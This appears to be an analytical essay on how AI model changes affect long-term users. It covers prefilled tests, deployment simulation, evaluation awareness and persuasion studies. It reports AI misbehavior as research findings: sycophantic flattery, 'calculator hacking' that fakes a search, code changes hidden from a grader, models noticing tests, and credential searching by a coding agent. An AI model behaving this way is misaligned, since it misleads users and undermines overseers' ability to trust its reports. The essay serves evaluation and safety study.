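In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations about ordinary tasks such as coding and math, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved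 the result. If safety works the same way, a single reply like "it's okay to stop" could cause most of the harm in a conversation of forty messages.

Anthropic ran its self-harm tests without the system prompt that Claude's app adds. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the app's system prompt raised that model's score with simulated users discussing suicide and self-harm from 69% to 90%, and Claude Fable 5's from 58% to 96%. People using the app may therefore have been safer than the prefilling scores suggest. But a system prompt that helps a model start well may help less once a conversation already contains bad replies.

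### Warmth and pushback

The sycophancy scores are much worse. When Opus 4.5 continued a broad set of older conversations, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. Yet in conversations with a simulated user, all three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy (lower is better).

The same model can get both results because the simulated test mostly measures how often a model starts a behavior, while prefilling measures how often it stops one already in the conversation. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of starting to flatter the user in any given reply, but a 90% chance of continuing once flattery is in the conversation. If it writes every reply itself, about 96% of its twenty-reply conversations will contain no flattery. If it inherits a flattering conversation, it will stop only 10% of the time.

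Anthropic did not select conversations for the sycophancy set in which the old model had behaved badly, so some may have contained little to correct, which may also have lowered the scores. But that can't explain the gap between models. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of the conversations, so Opus 4.5 missed a correction that Haiku made in at least 27% of them.

Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. The ranking fits this explanation. So does a separate paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which found that training models to sound warm made them more sycophantic. That training had about twice the effect when the prompt included the user's own belief.

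But comparing three models that differ in many other ways gives only weak evidence for the warmth explanation, and warmth can't be the only factor. Opus 4.5, which pushed back less, had the best score on prefilled conversations about mental health and self-harm. A likely reason is that a user who mentions suicide gives the model a strong signal to change its approach, whatever its earlier replies were, while a user who is pleased with praise for a weak business plan does not. Anthropic could test the warmth explanation properly by training two copies of one model that differ only in warmth and having both continue the same old conversations.

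The post gives no sycophancy score for Opus 4.1 on the prefilled conversations, so it can't show whether Opus 4.5 regressed from its predecessor. It does suggest that someone who switched from Haiku 4.5 to the larger, more capable Opus 4.5 midway through a flattering chat would have been less likely to get a correction.

### Advice about relationships

Anthropic followed up with a study of ordinary use, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader judged 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

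In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

To turn these patterns into training data, Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to sway Claude, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios about relationships that used them. The model in training wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded each on how well it followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behavior.

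Anthropic tested the resulting models by prefilling them with real conversations, shared through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the other new model, also improved, and both did better across all personal guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat. It used the history well by relying on the user's earlier messages instead of the old model's replies.

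Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models and it had no comparison model trained without that data. The improvement may also be overstated if some of the conversations were ones in which Opus 4.6 itself had failed. The gains on subjects other than relationships are somewhat more convincing, because the new training scenarios did not cover those subjects. These results don't show how much Claude has improved since Opus 4.5 scored 10%, because the April test used different conversations and measured sycophancy instead of course-correction.

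Anthropic's reports on later models rely heavily on simulated users. The mental health section of the July 2026 Opus 5 card uses single messages and simulated conversations, but no prefilled ones. Without the app's system prompt, Opus 5 scored 69% on suicide and self-harm and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, a difference within the margins of error. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) measured flattery and other misleading behavior in about 4,100 simulated sessions.

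One of the Sonnet 5.5 tests does give the model a record of earlier work. Anthropic took programming sessions in which Claude had made code changes and hidden them from an automated grader, then asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarize the work. It disclosed the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This is encouraging, but admitting a fault in a summary is easier than telling a satisfied user that earlier advice was wrong.

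### People who don't press the button

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under one of Claude's replies sends the conversation to Anthropic. This gives the company real examples of rare problems, but the people who click differ from those who don't. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to rate a reply. Some people won't share a conversation about an affair or an illness. Someone the chatbot has persuaded of a delusion may have no complaint, and will appear in the sample only if they happen to click thumbs up.

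An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an old model flattered a bad plan in 10,000 conversations:

| | User noticed the flattery | User was pleased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that users sent to the company | 2% | 0.1% | – |
| Conversations in the test | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| New model corrects course | 80% | 20% | – |

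The new model does better when the user noticed the flattery, because those users often object in the chat and give it a reason to reconsider. It would correct course about 61% of the time in the test, but only 26% of the time across all 10,000 conversations. If people mostly shared the hardest cases, the test could instead underestimate how often the model corrects course.

Anthropic could check this for sycophancy by comparing the sycophantic conversations in its April study with those that users chose to share. The study graded a random sample of conversations, so the selection didn't depend on users clicking anything.

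### OpenAI's seeded conversations

OpenAI has a comparable method that doesn't depend on a feedback button. Its GPT-5.1 card describes the company's offline evaluations as typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models".

"Seeded" could mean that OpenAI kept conversations in which a past model had failed, or that it inserted bad replies into other conversations. The difference affects how realistic the test is, because in a real conversation the user's later messages respond to the bad reply. The sertraline user stopped her tablets because of what the old model told her, and her next message is about the symptoms. If a developer inserted the bad advice afterwards, her next message might not fit the advice, and the new model could more easily ignore it.

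OpenAI's standard is also easier to meet than Anthropic's course-correction. A reply passes if it contains nothing unsafe, so the mild warning in the sertraline example might pass even though it leaves the old advice in place. GPT-5.1 Instant's score of 88% on mental health therefore doesn't mean it would withdraw a past model's bad advice 88% of the time.

OpenAI can't tell from one run whether a model failed because of the bad replies, the length of the conversation or the difficulty of the subject. Running each conversation again with neutral replies in place of the bad ones would help separate these causes.

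The conversations should also contain replies from the model that users are leaving, which is GPT-5.3 Instant for those who moved to GPT-5.5 Instant. Testing every combination of old and new models would be expensive, but it may not be necessary. Khraishi and colleagues could explain 70–74% of the variation in their results with two numbers per model, one for how much its replies help or hurt the model that takes over and one for how well it performs after other models' replies. The rest came from particular pairings, which a developer would still have to test.

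### Removing or labeling the old replies

A company could leave out the old model's replies when a new model takes over. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models can often answer a follow-up from the user's messages alone. Of 50 follow-ups that models had answered better without the earlier replies, many contained all the instructions the model needed. Other follow-ups depend on the earlier replies, such as a request to change the second paragraph of a letter that the assistant wrote.

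If the earlier replies were left out, GPT-5.5 Instant's input would no longer include the advice to stop, so the model would probably warn the sertraline user as it would in a new chat. But it also couldn't tell her that the advice the chatbot had already given her was wrong.

Khraishi and colleagues instead suggest adding a short instruction at the handover. It could tell the new model that a different model wrote the earlier replies, and ask it to correct any mistakes in them. They did not test this. In one of Armstrong's models, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model's internal circuitry used its first answer. A handover instruction could therefore have a large effect, though not always the intended one.

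## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

Anthropic's prefilled tests and OpenAI's seeded ones measure how a new model handles difficult conversations. They can't measure how often the model would fail in everyday use, because the test conversations are not a random sample of everyday use. A company can estimate that rate before release with a shadow evaluation, which runs the new model on real users' inputs without showing them its responses, so that, unlike in an A/B test, no users are exposed to its mistakes.

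### Live messages or stored conversations

One way to do this is to copy live messages to the new model. When a user writes to the chatbot, the software sends the message to both models, along with the same memories and conversation history, and shows the user only the old model's reply. The new model therefore works from exactly the information the product has at that moment. The company has to pay for two replies and stop the new model from taking real actions. Otherwise, if both models can send email, a user's landlord could get the same complaint twice.

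A company can also replay stored conversations. It cuts each one off just before a reply from the old model and has the new model write that reply instead. It can run the same conversations through several candidate models, or generate ten replies to each to see which failures are consistent. But a web page or file that the old model used may have changed, and the stored record may lack some of the context.

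With either method, only the first new reply is a fair test, because the user's later messages were written in response to the old model. If GPT-5.5 Instant told the sertraline user to keep taking her tablets, her stored next message about the effects of stopping would no longer fit.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI replays stored conversations and calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

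1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehavior that the company isn't yet tracking.
4. Language-model graders with fixed instructions count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. These counts are the forecast.
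5. If the company releases X, the same graders score its real replies, and the company compares the results with the forecast.

The main quantity is

> r_c(X → Y) = the share of replies with misbehavior c when X answers conversation prefixes taken from Y

and the forecast is that this will be close to r_c(X), the rate after X's release. For example, r_hate(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) was 25.1 per 100,000 replies. The real rate for GPT-5.4 turned out to be 39.0.

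To predict whether a misbehavior will become more common, OpenAI compares r_c(X → Y) with r_c(Y → Y), in which the old model answers its own prefixes again. Any fault in the setup should affect both numbers similarly. On self-harm, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 per 100,000 and GPT-5.2's replayed rate was 6.2, which correctly predicted an improvement, as the real rate fell from 5.1 to 3.7. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a small regression.

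### Forecasting GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the results may not hold for the Instant models. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

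OpenAI reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. GPT-5.4 was the stricter test because the researchers publicly registered their predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

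The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The "no change" forecast assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The other converts a model's score on "challenging prompts", the difficult conversations from OpenAI's system cards, into an expected real-world rate of misbehavior. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the simulation if it were no better than the simpler method.

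| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Compared with "no change" | Compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before anyone saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting two errors | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

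The simulation never beat the "no change" baseline by a statistically significant margin. Its final advantage over testing with challenging prompts is only suggestive, because the researchers corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for making the corrections, since both errors had favored their own method.

The "no change" forecast did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. But it can never predict a regression, so OpenAI puts more weight on categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over the three model changes, the simulation and the challenging prompts both covered 13 such cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4, the simulation also came closer to the real rate than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories with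 large changes.

These results make the simulation look somewhat better than it is. The categories were chosen because they changed, so predicting "no change" is bound to do badly on them, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were also ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and challenging prompts score 7 out of 10.

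For someone looking for regressions, a more useful question is how many real increases each method would have caught. Williams and colleagues list all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, and 14 of them were increases:

| | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Increases correctly predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Decreases wrongly predicted to be increases, out of 13 | 2 | 5 |

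By this count, the simulation caught no more regressions than the older tests, but it gave fewer false alarms. The two methods missed some different increases, so a company that investigated every warning from either one would have caught 11 of the 14, with five false alarms. Both missed the rise in sexual content from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, which is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates.

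### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

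Calculator hacking is also the best example of the simulation revealing a new behavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their automated audit on a simulated release of that model. The same method could reveal a problem and still produce a badly wrong estimate of how common it was. Finding one fairly common behavior is also limited evidence that the audit would find other new behaviors.

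To find the causes of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r_c(5.4 → 5.4) with the real rate | Errors from the simulated environment |
| r_c(5.4 → 5.2) with r_c(5.4 → 5.4) | Errors from using the older model's conversations |
| r_c(5.4 → 5.2) with the real rate | The total error |

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main fault was that the replies were generated with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be much better, though only another comparison with real outcomes can confirm that.

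The 2.5-fold figure suggests that tests of model changes can reasonably use an older model's conversations in place of the ones the new model will have. But all four models belong to the GPT-5 series, and people may use a very different model in new ways.

Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. In a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest shifts came with model changes. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, though their own samples covered up to three months.

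### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. To check whether replayed conversations can be distinguished from real use, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% for six groups of traditional tests.

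The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before answering, looking for statements that its alignment was being tested. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 1.2–26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage for personal conversations. The traditional tests included math competitions, coding tasks and artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, which are easy to recognize as tests. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real use, and the company says tests built that way don't have this problem. GPT-5.2 also continued its own conversations in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a model would notice that another model wrote the earlier replies.

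Newer models may be more likely to notice that a replayed conversation is a test. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. The replays used simulated files and tools, which give a model more clues that it is being tested than an ordinary chat does.

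### What it shows about people with long histories

Emotional reliance and mental health are both among the 20 categories. Along with self-harm, these are the categories most relevant to the vulnerable existing users discussed so far, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts for them were poor. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
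|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

A forecast of no change would have been closer in all three cases. The miss on emotional reliance is the most serious, because the actual rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's and the forecast did not predict an increase. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If OpenAI replayed one message from each of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast rests on about 21 flagged replies, and the real rate would have produced about 64. Neither category counts toward the 92% figure, because the researchers had no challenging-prompts results to compare them with.

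The simulated environment must explain part of this error, since using older conversations alone never made a forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A change in who was using the model may also have contributed. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from before GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from after. People who had been close to GPT-4o could have brought more emotional conversations to the newer models. This is speculation, but OpenAI could test it by comparing r_c(5.4 → 5.2) with r_c(5.4 → 5.4) for emotional reliance.

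The study can't show how a model change affects long-running users as a group, partly because it samples messages instead of people. Someone who writes a hundred messages a day is a hundred times as likely to appear as someone who writes one, so heavy users are well represented, but the published results don't separate them from everyone else. If people with very long histories write 2% of messages, a sample of 200,000 would include 4,000 of theirs. If the new model then raised their rate of unsafe replies from 10 to 100 per 100,000, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 4, which would be easy to miss in the total.

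The simulation also regenerates just one reply per conversation, and the graders judge only that reply. Williams and colleagues say that early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may be true of average rates, but harm could still build up over weeks without any single bad reply. The 20 categories don't include general sycophancy, so the simulation would catch an update like the one in April 2025 only if the automated audit flagged it.

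Neither the paper nor its appendices mention stored memories or custom instructions. If the replay left them out, the new model would have answered the sertraline user without the notes about her medication or her request not to send her to a doctor every time. Removing personal details before the replay could also have altered any memories that remained. OpenAI could measure the effect by running the simulation with and without memories and checking which version came closer to the real rates.

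The sample also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with a file attached, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and excluding attachments removes conversations in which someone uploads a hospital letter and asks what it means. A new model will have to handle all of these conversations, which could be safer or less safe than those in the sample.

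### Rare failures and frequent users

A simulation can miss a failure entirely if it is rare enough. Suppose a new model does something catastrophic in one conversation in 10 million, and the company replays a random sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

so about nine times in ten, the test would find nothing. The company would need around 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 80 times a week. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

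A company can catch more rare failures by replaying more of the conversations in which it expects them. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about suicide, and that the catastrophic failure happens in one of every 10,000 of those. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 about suicide, and the company could expect 0.1 failures among them. If it instead replayed 100,000 conversations about suicide, it could expect ten failures. It would then divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the rate for all conversations.

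Williams and colleagues recommend this approach, known as stratified sampling, for future versions. OpenAI has also introduced LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the most useful conversations for safety tests. Stratified sampling would work well for existing users because a company could replay extra conversations from people with old accounts or many stored memories. However, the company would have to know in advance which conversations are risky.

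A low rate per message can also be misleading for people who use a chatbot constantly. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies. Someone who sends about 14 messages a day will send 10,000 in two years. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that this person meets the failure at least once is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

For a person who sends 100 messages in total, it is about 1%.

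The risk probably varies from user to user. Suppose the failures affect only 5% of the people who send 10,000 messages. Each of them would get about 20 such replies and the other 95% would get none, yet the overall rate would still be 10 per 100,000. Most heavy users would then have a risk well below 63%, and a few would be in much more danger. Researchers can't use a random sample of messages with the identifiers removed to determine whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated among a few people.

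By the same arithmetic, the forecast for emotional reliance works out to about one flagged reply per 10,000 messages, and the real rate to about three. Those averages include people who use ChatGPT only for coding or homework, so someone who talks to it every night about feeling lonely probably gets flagged replies more often.

### The cost in privacy

People whose conversations OpenAI replays never see the new replies, but the company is still using what they wrote for a purpose other than the original one. OpenAI says it used only data from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before replaying the conversations, and reported only aggregate results.

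Even with names removed, a long chat about a rare illness, a divorce and a job in a small town may identify one person. The longest histories are the most useful for finding regressions among existing users, but they are also the hardest to anonymize.

Better tests for long-term users would make this problem worse. A company has to know which messages came from the same person to measure how failures cluster, and it has to replay saved memories, which collect someone's most personal details in one place, to test their effect. It could reduce the risk by replacing account names with random codes, letting only software read the conversations, and deleting the copies after grading. Running the new model on live messages would also help, because the company could grade each reply immediately and keep only the score.

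Letting people opt out protects their privacy but leaves their conversations out of the safety test. If they tend to discuss more sensitive subjects, the forecast will be less accurate for their conversations than for other people's.

### A public version for outside auditors

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether a public collection could take their place. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when researchers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. OpenAI had newer models write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations.

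The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison, but an auditor who relied on it to approve a particular model change would often be wrong.

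*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned.

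Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for those kinds of dishonesty rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Anyone can use WildChat to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated safety tests, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favor OpenAI's models. A single ranking of overall behavior also can't show which users a model change would harm.

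The collection represents existing users especially poorly. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who agreed to publish their chats were probably also more careful about what they revealed. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long conversations that continue over several sessions. Those would help, but few people would want to publish two years of conversations about their health and relationships.

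### Later use

OpenAI has included replay results in some of its system cards. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card gave estimates from representative conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final reply in recent GPT-5.4 Thinking conversations. These estimates cover disallowed content in everyday use.

OpenAI has since applied the method to coding agents, which are much harder to replay realistically. An agent may read files, run programs and change data hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model doing that on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The company therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test with about 120,000 employee tasks, a judge that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,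 after OpenAI gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Monitors flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra searched for login credentials more often. OpenAI cautions that these results don't directly measure safety outside the company. They are even weaker evidence about safety in personal conversations.

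In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the default models that most ChatGPT users talk to. Its safety report for the change, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has results from difficult prompts and simulated users but no replay of representative conversations. When simulated users discussed self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant regression. OpenAI saw no such increase in live tests and said it would investigate the difference, as it had for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant.

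A large replay could help explain that difference. OpenAI could have both models answer the same stored conversations about self-harm, then compare the results for short and long chats, and for people with and without stored memories.

Anthropic's prefilled tests are the closest equivalent from another developer, but their conversations are not a random sample. The company's April study of personal guidance started from a random sample. If Anthropic had a new model answer those conversations again, it would get a forecast of the model's behavior that it could check after release.

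## Whether more capable models persuade or comply more

Replays and simulated conversations count unsafe replies, but the harm also depends on whether users believe those replies and act on them. Suppose an old model gives bad advice in 10 of every 1,000 conversations about medication, and users follow that advice 60% of the time. Six people act on bad advice. If the new model gives bad advice in 8 conversations but users follow it 80% of the time, the number rises to 6.4, even though a test that counts unsafe replies would rate the new model safer.

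An upgrade can change how persuasive a model is, how readily it complies with harmful requests, and how readily it agrees with the user. Greater capability could push each of these either way:

| Property | Meaning | Why an upgrade could raise it | Why an upgrade could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How far the model can shift a person's beliefs | The model has more facts and arguments to draw on | The company may train it to give balanced answers |
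| Compliance | How readily it grants a harmful request | It follows instructions better, and the company may have loosened its refusals | It is better at recognizing a harmful purpose behind innocent wording |
| Agreement | How readily it takes the user's side | Training on user ratings rewards flattery, and a better model can predict more accurately what will please | It is more likely to know when the user is wrong |

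Persuasiveness and compliance don't have to increase together. A model that convinces a user taking sertraline not to stop her tablets suddenly is more persuasive and less compliant than one that goes along with her. Its persuasiveness is good for her when its advice is right.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, which together covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

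The design let them separate several possible causes:

| What changed | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 points | Rose with size when later training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
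| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 points | Fell for the most persuasive models |
| Information about the user | +0.4 points | – |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave every model the same post-training, but size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which was probably several times larger. So a company can't tell from a model's size whether it will be more persuasive than the one it replaces.

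The two GPT-4o versions come closest to an ordinary model change because they had the same name and presumably the same size, but differed in their later training. The newer one dates from March 27, 2025, so it is probably the model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the sycophantic April update. People who kept GPT-4o selected may have moved to a model that could argue more convincingly but got more facts wrong when it did. However, the researchers told both versions to persuade, which OpenAI doesn't normally do in ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measured what the models could do, and their everyday behavior may have differed much less.

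Hackenburg and colleagues trained directly for persuasion by using about 56,000 conversations to build a model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company that trains on user reactions also uses people's responses to select replies, so it could make a model more persuasive without trying to change anyone's politics.

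The most persuasive models made many claims in their replies. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Models were less persuasive when they appealed to the person's moral values than when they were simply told to be persuasive.

The drop in accuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The March GPT-4o's claims were 62% accurate under ordinary instructions to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

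The small effect of personalization is weak evidence about existing users, because the models received at most a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic details. ChatGPT may have stored years of a user's worries, and it can use them in conversations about subjects that matter more to that user than housing policy.

### Newer models against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 for the AI models.

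The models' advantage came from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the models were limited to human length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. If this holds for ordinary chats, a new default model that writes longer, denser answers could be more persuasive even if nobody trained it to be. A company could easily check for this by counting claims in the old and new models' replies.

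Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims.

This study is less useful for comparing generations of models because it was designed to compare AI with humans, and its main results pool GPT-4o with newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, which fits the idea that newer models persuade better, but it differs from the others in much more than age. The average effect was also larger than in the 2025 experiments, where instructing models to use facts produced an effect of 10.6 points. But the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue best, so the choice of issues may explain the increase.

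Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise before the next election, but less so about decisions people make the same evening. If a chatbot convinces the sertraline user to stay off her tablets, changing her mind months later would make little difference.

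### When the user came to talk about something else

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly worked arguments about universal basic income into its conversations with participants for eight weeks. Among 2,566 people, the estimated shift in how they would vote was one percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no effect. Yet in a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single conversation in which an AI assistant openly argued against their existing views shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. That is clearly a substantial effect, though the two figures use different scales.

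A slight political slant in a new model would therefore probably have little effect on someone who uses it for recipes and spreadsheets. The model's answer is more likely to affect the sertraline user, because she went to it with a question.

### Whether people act on the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

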